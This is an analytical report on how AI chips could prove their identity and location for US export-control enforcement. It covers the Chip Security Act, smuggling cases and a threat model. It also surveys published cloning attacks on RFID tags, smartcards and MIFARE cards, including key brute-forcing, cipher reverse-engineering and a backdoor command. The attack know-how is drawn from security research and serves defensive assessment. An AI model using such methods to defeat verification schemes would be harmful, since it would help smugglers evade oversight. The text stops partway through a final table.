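# Hardware identity for AI chips and the record of RFID, smartcard and TPM cloning

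## What an AI chip's identity is and why governments want to check it

An AI chip's hardware identity is a secret or physical property that a checker can use to distinguish it from every other chip, including those from the same production line. Governments are interested in it because the United States restricts who may buy the most advanced AI chips, and smugglers evade the restrictions. If officials could check a chip's identity and approximate location over a network, they could notice when it went missing. Some advocates also want to use hardware identity to verify compliance with any future treaty between states that limits AI.

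AI chips, also called AI accelerators, carry out a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. These operations make up most of the work of training and running a large AI model. The best-known accelerators are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Server makers mount several of them in one machine, and operators fill data centres with thousands of these machines. The US government treats their supply as a matter of national security because whoever has more accelerators can train and run more capable models, including for military purposes.

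### How restricted chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026) that two features of the trade help smugglers. First, American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American law enforcement has few chances to intercept a shipment. Second, the designer often does not sell to the final user. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the firm that uses it, and it can be diverted at each sale.

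Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The total is uncertain because much of the smuggling may be undetected. US indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, and at the think tank CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the total from the known cases, but any such estimate depends on an assumption about how much smuggling nobody has detected. Feldgoise gave 50% and 90% as examples of what the undetected share might be. The true total would be twice the detected number at 50% and ten times that number at 90%, a fivefold difference based on the same known cases.

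Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country, but he gave no figure (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), by Chris McGuire, a senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, recounts its history, drawing partly on the New York Times. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly incorporated Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner, and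 four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and raised billions of dollars, which it used to buy chips. The sellers needed no licence because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections at which, Huang testified, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it. Huang maintains that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and investigators have yet to establish what happened to the chips. Whatever they find, the case shows the appeal of querying chips directly, because the paperwork was in order and inspectors could look only where Megaspeed allowed.

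The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Feldgoise does not expect these sources, or any added check on chips, to end smuggling. A location check would give investigators leads by flagging chips that are out of place, and it would force smugglers to spend money on defeating it. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling that extra cost would deter.

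A Chinese firm can also evade export controls by renting accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and using them over the internet. The Commerce Department responded on 16 November 2026 with a rule that bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy. The rule also requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Knowing which chip is in which building does not help to enforce the rental ban, because the rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

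### The rules at the start of December 2026

The main proposal for checking exported chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an MIT Technology Review interview that Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

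By July the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the plan to add three export-control measures aimed at China. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and negotiations with the Senate ran into the winter. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three measures the last approval they needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days.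 On 5 December McGuire thought Congress would probably pass all three measures by the end of the year.

A detailed draft of the chip provisions has been public since 28 June, when Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding them to the House bill. The final text may differ. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to make sure every covered chip that goes abroad has a "chip security mechanism", meaning a way to reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. The provisions cover data-centre accelerators but not consumer products. Countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary adds.

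The mechanism does not have to involve the chip's identity. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, as would periodic statements by an American company that all its chips are accounted for, provided the company keeps continuous control of them. Another option is ping-based location verification, which sets an upper limit on a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its authenticated reply. The Secretary may accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

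The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The Secretary has 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms the department plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and one year to issue the final rule and bring the requirement into force. If the President signs the bill in December 2026, exporters may have until December 2027 to comply. A review of possible improvements is due within two years of enactment, and the Secretary may then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March committee text with the original bill and found that the main deadline had moved from 180 days to one year and the review deadline from one year to two. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but comparing the deadlines in two texts requires little of it.

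The June draft is also weaker in two places than the March text that Rehman quotes. It requires mechanisms only as far as they fit the Secretary's own recommendations, whereas the March text required them "to the maximum extent practicable". The March text required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location the mechanism failed to confirm, including chips that showed signs of tampering. Under the June draft, the rule "may" include such a duty. A missed or suspicious reply is the most useful result a checking scheme can produce, and under the June wording the government might not hear of it.

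The Huizenga draft does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, or one that could interfere with how the chip works, such as a remote kill switch. The first requirement must also use techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. The first rules will therefore probably have to work with whatever identity chipmakers already build in. The two-year review must estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale.

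On 30 November, without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company's purpose as "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and offers it for free. The company describes it as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its products, using cryptography to check the integrity of each GPU. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

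The software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Honest firms may adopt the tool with little pressure. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt it if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Smugglers have no such reason to enrol their chips, and the system receives no suspicious responses from chips that were never enrolled.

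### From a serial number to a signed statement

Suppose a maker sells a chip with the serial number 4711 to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A year later, an official in Washington wants to check on it remotely. The chip would have to prove to the official that it is chip 4711. The official is the verifier, the party that checks the chip's answer.

A serial number is useful for keeping records, but it doesn't prove a chip's identity, because anyone who has read the number can repeat it. If the official asks for the serial number, a laptop can send "4711" as easily as the chip can.

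The maker gives the chip a secret key, a long random number stored inside it. A typical key has 256 binary digits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many to guess. The chip cannot just send the key to the official, because an eavesdropper could copy it and use it for ever.

Challenge and response avoids this problem. The official sends a fresh random number, the challenge *c*. The chip combines it with its key *k* and returns *r* = F(*k*, *c*), where F is a publicly known function that mixes the two so thoroughly that *r* does not reveal *k*. The official, who also has *k*, does the same calculation and compares the results. An eavesdropper who records the response can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. The weakness is that the official needs a copy of each chip's key, so a dishonest official, or anyone who steals the official's list of keys, can impersonate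 every chip on it.

A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The chip has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays inside it and a public key that anyone may have. The chip signs the challenge with the private key, and the official can use the public key to check the signature but not to produce one. This is secure only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one, which depends on certain mathematical problems remaining hard. There is some doubt that they will. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that, the day before Huang's hearing, the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. An accelerator may stay in service for years, so it matters whether its maker can replace the signature method after the sale.

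The official still has to know that this public key belongs to chip 4711 and not to another device. The maker therefore issues a certificate, a short signed statement that links the public key to the serial number. Makers usually keep their most important key, the root key, locked away and offline. They use it to sign certificates for a few working keys, which they then use to sign the certificates of individual chips. The official follows this certificate chain up from chip 4711, checking each signature with the key above it, until reaching a root key that the official already trusts. A thief who obtained a working key could issue valid certificates for chips that were never made.

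One part of the chip stores the private key and makes the signatures. Engineers call it the root of trust because everything else assumes that it works correctly and the official has no independent way to test it from Washington. Before the chip starts its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, the root of trust usually also computes a hash of that firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.

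With these pieces the chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which device it is and what firmware it runs. In the example, the chip signs the official's challenge together with its identity and the fingerprint of its firmware. The official then checks the signature, follows the certificate chain, confirms that the challenge is the one just sent, and looks up the fingerprint in a list of approved versions. (The draft Chip Security Act uses "attestation" in another sense, for a company's word that its chips are accounted for.)

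If every check succeeds, the official has learned only that something with access to chip 4711's private key received the challenge and signed it. The chip might be in Shenzhen, with a computer in Kuala Lumpur relaying its answers. Or someone might have copied the key, in which case a small program in Kuala Lumpur can answer every challenge correctly while the real chip trains models elsewhere. Checking signatures will not expose the copy, because its signatures are genuine. The official has to trust that nobody copied the key out of the chip during a year in a building that the official does not control.

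### The devices that came before

Engineers have been asking small devices to identify themselves in this way, or in simpler ways, for decades.

An RFID tag is a small chip that communicates with a reader by radio. Manufacturers put these tags in labels, access cards and car keys. The simplest tags send only a fixed number, while better ones hold a secret key and use it to answer a challenge from the reader.

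A smartcard is a card, such as a bank card or a phone's SIM, with a processor that keeps a secret key. Its designers have to plan for thieves who have the card, and sometimes for a dishonest cardholder.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or equivalent firmware, that holds cryptographic keys for a computer. It can attest to the software the computer loaded at startup, so it is the closest of these technologies to the root of trust in an AI chip.

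A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences that arise in manufacturing. A chip can use that output as a fingerprint or derive a key from it, so the maker doesn't have to store a key permanently.

Attackers have cloned or impersonated devices of all four kinds, including some whose makers had advertised them as secure. An AI accelerator relies on the same ingredients, costs far more than a bank card, and is held throughout its use by the party it may have to report on, so there is little reason to expect its identity to be more secure.

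## Deciding what the chip must prove, and against whom

Spoofing means making a verifier accept a false claim about a chip's identity, state or location, so "resists spoofing" has no definite meaning until somebody names the claim and the attacker. A secret key in unprotected memory may stop a dealer who wants to pass off a counterfeit, but it won't stop an engineer with a good laboratory for long. Even a key that no laboratory can extract does not show where the chip is, unless the verifier also measures how long the chip takes to respond.

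### Five claims

The official in Washington might want to establish any of five things about chip 4711:

1. *Genuineness*: the chip came from the maker whose name is on it.
2. *Number*: it is chip 4711 and no other.
3. *Firmware*: it runs a version that the official has approved.
4. *Place*: it is in or near Kuala Lumpur.
5. *Work*: it is the chip carrying out the computation that the official cares about.

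Evidence that supports one claim about a chip may not support another. If a maker put the same key in every chip of a model, a valid signature would show that a chip is genuine but not how many chips there are. Giving each chip its own key and certificate settles both. The firmware claim depends on whether the root of trust measured the firmware correctly. Proving location requires another kind of evidence in addition to the signature. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank study, divides ping-based schemes into a part that calculates distance from the travel time of messages and a part that proves which device is replying. If the owner has copied the key, the timing still works, but it measures the distance to the device holding the copy.

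Which claims matter depends on the purpose. Someone buying used accelerators mostly cares about genuineness. An export-control officer needs the number and the place, though a weaker place claim, that the chip is not in China, may be enough. IAPS treats this as a separate and easier problem, because the officer only has to rule out some countries, not find the chip. The ban on renting large quantities of chips to Chinese customers depends on who is using them and for what, so the work claim is the closest of the five to what an enforcer would need.

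A scheme can prove that a chip is genuine without proving that the chip did a particular computation. Suppose the operator in Kuala Lumpur has promised to train a certain model only on registered chips, so that officials can add up how much computing it used. An official sends a challenge to the machine that is training the model. The machine passes the challenge to chip 4711, which sits idle in the next rack, and chip 4711 signs it. The signature is valid, and the chip is genuine, with the number, firmware and location that the operator declared. But an unregistered accelerator is training the model, and the official can't detect this from the signature because it doesn't connect chip 4711 with the computation.

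Even a scheme that proved all five claims would cover only the chips officials know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses from searching for undeclared ones, including uses in hidden data centres. Chip identity can help check declared uses and account for known data centres.

### Six kinds of spoofing

The simplest method is to copy a number. Mobile networks compare each phone's identification number with a list of stolen phones, which IAPS gives as a familiar example of a device reporting on itself. The phone encrypts the number to protect it from eavesdroppers on its way to the network, but it signs nothing, so the network cannot tell a phone's own number from one that somebody has written into it. Copying defeats the genuineness and number claims wherever the verifier checks only a number. It also works on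 boxes, and relabelled goods appear in the US prosecutions that EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarises.

A cloned key does much more damage. A program that holds chip 4711's key can sign a report of whatever firmware the official wants to see, and if somebody runs the program in Kuala Lumpur, its replies arrive in time to pass the location check. Cloning therefore defeats the checks on genuineness, number, firmware and place, and also the check on work if the only evidence for the work is another signature made with the same key.

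A replayed answer is a recording of a genuine one, perhaps made before somebody changed the chip's firmware. Replay can defeat any of the claims if the scheme accepts old answers, but it fails if each check uses a fresh challenge.

In a relay attack, the genuine chip answers the challenge from somewhere else. The key never leaves the chip, so protecting the key better does not help. Anything the answer proves about the chip's genuineness, serial number or firmware is true of the chip that answered, but the claims about where it is and what work it is doing are false. Suppose a chip that is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur is actually in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so relaying a challenge there and back takes at least 25 milliseconds. An official with a server near Kuala Lumpur could detect that delay, but only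 by timing the answer and setting a tight limit.

A decoy is a device left where the verifier expects the chip. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse them of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Such decoys defeat the place claim if the inspector only looks at the machines and counts them. An inspector who sent each machine a challenge would expose the decoys, unless they held cloned keys or relayed the challenges to the real chips.

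Fraud at registration happens before anyone sends a challenge. A front company might give a false owner or address, or someone at the factory might issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist. Every later signature is then valid even though the record behind it is false. A false address defeats the claim about where a chip is, and a false certificate defeats the claims about whether chips are genuine and how many there are. IAPS argues that a central chip registry would make location spoofing much harder, because smugglers would need chips registered close to where they meant to use them. That is probably right, but smugglers would then have a strong reason to corrupt the registry.

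An owner can also block the chip's messages. This isn't spoofing, because it involves no false claim, but the official still has to decide how to treat missing messages, which power cuts and bad cables can also cause. If the rules treat them as harmless, a smuggler can block the messages instead of using any of the six methods.

### Five attackers

What an attacker can do depends on equipment, money, time, the number of chips available and access to the chip. The entries below are planning assumptions. Prosecutions give a rough idea of the money and quantities involved, but much less information about technical skill.

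| Attacker | Access | Equipment | Money | Time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Holds the chips between purchase and sale | Ordinary computers and tools | Small budget for technical work | Days or weeks | One shipment at a time |
| Smuggling ring | Owns chips through front companies | Rents what it needs | Millions of dollars | Months | Thousands |
| Operator with a laboratory | Runs the chips in its own building | Owns good test benches, rents costlier machines | Millions of dollars | Years | Hundreds or thousands, and can sacrifice a few |
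| State | Any chip it can buy or seize, and perhaps its suppliers | The best laboratories | No practical limit | Years | Thousands |
| Insider at the maker | Keys, factory systems or design files, perhaps never the chip | The maker's own | Needs almost none | As long as the job lasts | Every chip that the key or design covers |

The reseller has the least equipment but may handle large sums. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

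Smuggling rings move larger quantities. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that a consultant to Super Micro has admitted helping to divert servers worth billions of dollars to China, and one inspection in the cases EconoTimes describes involved 2,107 servers. A ring with $2.5 billion of goods could spend one per cent of their value, $25 million, on defeating a location check. So far the allegations describe forged papers, false labels and dummy machines. These were enough because nobody was querying the chips themselves, so they are poor evidence of what a ring would do once somebody did.

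The insider may be anyone from a factory technician to a manager. Taiwan has indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal exports of AI servers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The accusation does not involve the maker's signing keys, and an insider with access to those could do far more harm.

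These attackers can also work together. A ring that lacks a laboratory can pay an operator who has one, and either can bribe an insider. The next table lists, for each claim, the kinds of spoofing that defeat it and the attackers with the most to gain. It omits the insider, who gains by selling help to the others, and replay, which a fresh challenge prevents.

| Claim | Defeated by | Who gains most |
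|---|---|---|
| Genuineness | Copied number, cloned key, fraud at registration | Reseller |
| Number | Copied number, cloned key, fraud at registration | Reseller, smuggling ring |
| Firmware | Cloned key | Operator, state |
| Place | Cloned key, relay, decoy, fraud at registration | Smuggling ring, operator, state |
| Work | Relay, cloned key | Operator, state |

### How earlier classifications rank attackers

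In 1991 Abraham and colleagues at IBM proposed three classes of attacker on secure hardware, which Anderson and Kuhn (1996) reproduce in *Tamper Resistance*. Class I consists of clever outsiders with moderate equipment, who mostly exploit existing weaknesses. Class II consists of knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and tools. Class III consists of funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and design new attacks. The reseller fits Class I, the insider Class II and the state Class III. An operator with a laboratory falls between Class II and Class III. The smuggling ring fits none of the classes well, because it may have a large organisation's money but no technical knowledge of its own.

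Attackers can buy the knowledge, and the boundaries between IBM's classes of attacker were already weak in 1996. Anderson and Kuhn reported that students sometimes got to use professional chip laboratories and that low-budget attackers could rent time on machines costing several million dollars. They thought the critical question was whether the attacker could get unsupervised access to the device, a factor the IBM classes leave out.

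Recent work on AI chips sorts attackers differently. IAPS uses three categories from Aarne, Fist and Withers, based on attackers' resources and fear of discovery. Minimally adversarial owners, such as American technology companies, spend little on attacks and strongly prefer not to be caught. Covertly adversarial owners, such as international shell companies, spend substantially but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial owners, such as rogue states, spend heavily and do not mind being discovered.

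In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. Ansari expects commercial actors to look for flaws in firmware and the other two groups to attempt physical attacks. In Ansari's view, even a state could not afford to open and probe thousands of chips one by one, and would do better to plant a weakness during design, packaging or manufacturing. Ansari concludes that protection need only make cheating more expensive than compliance for the weaker groups, and ensure that a state's attack leaves detectable traces.

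Both halves of that conclusion have problems. A company dodging a licence fee could comply by paying the fee, but a smuggler could comply only by going without the chips, so an attack can cost almost as much as the chips are worth to the final buyer and still be profitable. Traces of tampering are useful only if an inspector gets to see the chip. That may happen under a treaty with inspections, but not with smuggled chips, which are by definition somewhere the inspectors are not looking.

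Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, uses points to score the effort an attack takes instead of sorting attackers into classes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the version for smartcards, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators award points for six factors: time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, the number of samples the attacker needs, equipment, and access to special test samples with weakened protection or known secrets. They score inventing an attack separately from repeating it on another device, then add the two scores.

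In an invented example, an expert spends two months developing an attack, using public information, a handful of cards and equipment costing between €10,000 and €200,000. That scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, a total of 13. A less skilled person with instructions and similar equipment can then repeat the attack on another card within a week, which scores 4 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 10. The two stages together score 23. The scale runs from "basic" at 16 points through "enhanced-basic" and "moderate" to "high" at 31, and a card whose easiest attack scores 23 counts as resisting enhanced-basic attackers.

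If the first attack reveals a master key shared by all the cards, ENISA awards no points for repeating the attack, because the instructions already contain the key. The score falls to 13, too low for any rating, although the laboratory work was as hard as before.

The two halves of the score matter more for AI chips than the total. If inventing an attack takes effort *I* and each repetition takes effort *E*, spoofing *n* chips takes *I* + *nE*, or *I*/*n* + *E* per chip. A ring with thousands of chips can spread a very large *I* over all of them, so only a large *E* might stop it. If each repetition occupies a test bench for five days, a thousand chips would take one bench almost fourteen years, or ten benches more than a year. This is Ansari's argument about scale, and it is a good one as long as every chip has its own key and attacking one chip yields nothing that works on the next. It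 does not apply to a stolen signing key, and it barely applies to a relay, where a repetition may need only a network connection.

### When the owner is the attacker

The smartcard scoring also assumes that an attacker may run out of time. In ENISA's example, a card contains only its own keys and the system deactivates them within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. Even for keys shared across a whole system, the suggested limit is three to five years, after which a new generation of cards has normally replaced the old one.

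This works for a bank card because its holder is usually on the bank's side. If the card is stolen or copied, the holder stands to lose money, notices, and calls the bank. The owner of a smuggled AI chip does not report it missing, because the owner is the person trying to deceive the verifier. The owner also has physical possession of the chip for as long as it is worth running, and can perfect an attack on a few lawfully bought chips before diverting the rest.

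Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, explain the difference by asking who controls each part of a smartcard system. They distinguish the cardholder, the owner of the data on the card, the issuer, the manufacturers and the owner of the terminal. When a card holds the user's own digital credentials, the cardholder and the data owner are the same person, so their interests don't conflict. With a stored-value card, which holds money as a number in its memory, they are opponents, because a cardholder who can change the number can create money. The cardholder can take the card to a laboratory, try any experiment, and destroy cards to learn how they work. By 1999 attacks of this kind had been particularly effective against pay-TV cards, whose holders wanted to watch channels they had not paid for. An AI chip under export control is like the pay-TV card because its owner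 possesses the chip but the key inside it serves the verifier.

Schneier and Shostack suggest that phone companies keep each customer's balance in their own database and store only an account number on the card, protected if necessary by challenge and response. They write that an issuer who stores valuable data on the card "should not be surprised when those bits are attacked". Export officials can record a chip's owner and declared address in a database, but to establish where the chip actually is, they depend on a secret kept in the opponent's building.

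Banks used the opposite arrangement for the machines that generate and check customers' PINs. Anderson and Kuhn noted that a service engineer could disable the tamper protection of one such machine on one visit and extract its keys on the next. The banks did not consider this a problem because they kept the machines under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. With an AI chip, the attacker may be the person who controls the room and arranges the service visits.

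Unlike the pay-TV pirate, the owner needs the chip to keep working. A pirate could ruin dozens of cheap cards to find a secret that worked in all of them. A smuggler wants to use the accelerator, so an extraction that wrecks the chip is worth attempting only if it reveals something that helps with other chips. A maker can take advantage of this by giving every chip its own key and making the key hard to reach without destroying the chip.

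## Examining the proof of identity and the making of keys, with RFID as the warning

Extracting a key from a chip is the hard way to impersonate it. An assessor should first check for two easier ways, which rarely requires a laboratory. If the proof of identity is weak, an outsider can watch the chip answer a few challenges and then forge its answers. If the maker generated the key badly, or somebody copied it at the factory, the attacker may never need to go near the chip. The makers of RFID tags got the proof wrong several times, and researchers recorded how little it cost to exploit the flaws.

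### Tags that only send a number

The simplest tags hold no key. The American company VeriChip sold one to be implanted in people. It was a glass capsule the size of a grain of rice that sent an unencrypted 16-digit number to a nearby reader. Hospitals could use the number to look up a patient's records, and a few people used their implants to open office doors. By early 2006 the computer scientist Jonathan Westhues had cloned the implant in the journalist Annalee Newitz's arm. His home-made device recorded the tag's radio signal and played it back to another reader, according to RFID Journal's *Tag Implants May Be Dangerous for Security Apps, Says Group* (2006).

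The copy was of little use for stealing medical records, because they were behind a password and the company emailed patients whenever somebody opened their account. But the copy would work as well as the original at an office door with no second check. Westhues wrote up the problem with three co-authors, including John Halamka, a hospital's chief information officer who had a VeriChip implant himself. They concluded that the implant should be used to identify people but never to prove who they were. They also advised against making it impossible to copy, because thieves might then cut it out of someone's body. VeriChip replied that customers should combine the implant with another form of identification, and that nobody had tested whether a stranger could read one secretly on a train. The second point was fair, but the copy of Newitz's implant had already shown that copying worked.

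The US government chose a similar tag for its passport card, which it began issuing in 2008 for land and sea crossings. Warehouses put this type of tag on pallets, and it costs less than ten cents. The Department of Homeland Security had described the tag's serial number, which the manufacturer can lock at the factory, as a "powerful tool" against cloning. In *EPC RFID Tag Security Weaknesses and Defenses* (2009), Koscher, Juels and colleagues reported that the card they examined had no such number, only codes for the manufacturer, model and settings. The department told them that it had learned of the unique serial numbers too late to include them. The researchers could read a card from 50 metres away in a long hallway, and they needed only a single read to copy a card's readable data onto an ordinary tag from the same manufacturer. A unique serial number would have helped only against simple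 copying, since a programmable radio device can send any number.

A clone would not necessarily get anyone across the border. The tag also held a secret PIN that the team could not copy, though they thought border posts probably did not check it. More importantly, the tag's number calls up a photograph of the cardholder, which an officer compares with the traveller. An official who checks an accelerator remotely has no such photograph to compare, and one would not help because accelerators of the same model look alike. An AI-chip scheme that relies on serial numbers alone would therefore be weaker than the passport card.

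### Short keys and secret ciphers

Texas Instruments' Digital Signature Transponder (DST) held a cryptographic key and used it to answer challenges. By 2005 drivers had more than seven million of these tags for paying at petrol stations, under the name Speedpass. Carmakers also put them in ignition keys, so that the engine would start only if the tag answered correctly. But the cryptographic key was only 40 bits long, and the company relied on its own unpublished cipher.

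Bono, Green and colleagues (2005), in *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, worked out the cipher from a rough published diagram and experiments on tags whose keys they could set. They could then find any tag's key by trying every possibility. A fast PC tried fewer than 200,000 keys a second, while a circuit board costing under $200, with a chip the team configured for this task, tried nearly 16 million. Sixteen boards cost less than $3,500 and could find a key in under an hour. The search needed only two of the tag's answers, which a hidden reader could collect in a quarter of a second from a few inches away. The team used a simulated copy of their own Speedpass to buy petrol several times in one day, and started their own Ford with a simulated tag and a bare metal key.

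The consequences differed because Speedpass was online and the car was not. ExxonMobil, which ran Speedpass, looked for suspicious payments and could disable a tag. A car had no such protection, so the immobiliser was useless once a thief had the key. An AI-chip scheme is also online, but its verifier would have more trouble noticing a clone than ExxonMobil would. A customer whose Speedpass has been cloned keeps using the original, so the two sets of payments eventually conflict, whereas the owner of a diverted accelerator can keep the original away from the verifier so that only the clone ever responds.

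The MIFARE Classic, made by NXP Semiconductors, had the same two weaknesses, a 48-bit key and a secret cipher. NXP estimated that about 200 million were in use in 2008, in building passes and in travel cards such as London's Oyster. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008) describes how Nohl, Evans and colleagues reconstructed the cipher after it had been secret for 14 years. They used photographs of the chip's layers, taken through a standard optical microscope, and the traffic between cards and readers. They found no protection against this on the chip. Auguste Kerckhoffs had advised in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, but once this one was known, an array of 64 configurable chips could try all 2⁴⁸ keys in under 50 minutes.

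Fifty minutes for 2⁴⁸ keys is about 94 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 50 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 80-bit difference between the last two rows multiplies it by 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. A billion such arrays working together on a 128-bit key would need about eight times the present age of the universe. Signature keys need to be longer than 128 bits because attackers have faster methods than trying them one by one. The standard general method takes about 2¹⁹² steps to break a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, a common choice in server hardware, which is still far more than 2¹²⁸.

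A long key doesn't help if an attacker can use a weakness in the cipher to recover it. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) found such a weakness and recovered the key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. They needed one or two exchanges with a genuine reader and a home-made device with about €40 of hardware. With the key they could clone a card, or restore it to an earlier state, which is valuable if the card stores money. They carried out the attacks on the Oyster card and its Dutch equivalent. NXP asked a court to stop them from publishing, but the judge refused, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008).

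Manufacturers then released hardened versions. *Ciphertext only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015) describes an attack that recovered keys from several of them within minutes, using consumer-grade hardware and wireless contact with the card alone. Teuwen (2024) explains in *MIFARE Classic* that some of the flaws are in the protocol, so a card that corrected them would no longer work with existing readers. Operators who had installed thousands of readers kept buying compatible cards. Officials who design a chip-checking scheme may face the same pressure to keep a flawed protocol once millions of chips in service support no other.

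### One key for every card

In 2020 Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, the leading Chinese maker of unlicensed MIFARE-compatible chips, released the FM11RF08S. It resisted every attack known at the time that needed only the card. Teuwen, of the security company Quarkslab, found that the chip also accepted an undocumented command protected by a separate key, which was the same in every FM11RF08S. Quarkslab (2024) calls the command a hardware backdoor. Anyone who knows that key and has the card for a few minutes can recover all the card's other keys, even if the operator gave every card different ones, and someone in the supply chain could do it instantly.

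A second key of this kind worked on Fudan's previous model and on some old cards made by NXP and Infineon. Quarkslab found the Fudan cards in hotels across the United States, Europe and India, and suspected that many buyers did not know whose chips they had. The designers may have meant the command for factory testing or for a malicious purpose. Either way, a hotel that had given every card its own keys was still exposed, and could not have learned of the command from the data sheet.

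None of these attacks required anyone to open the tag they wanted to copy:

| Tag | Key length | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriChip | No key | One read at close range | Home-made recorder | A copy that readers accept |
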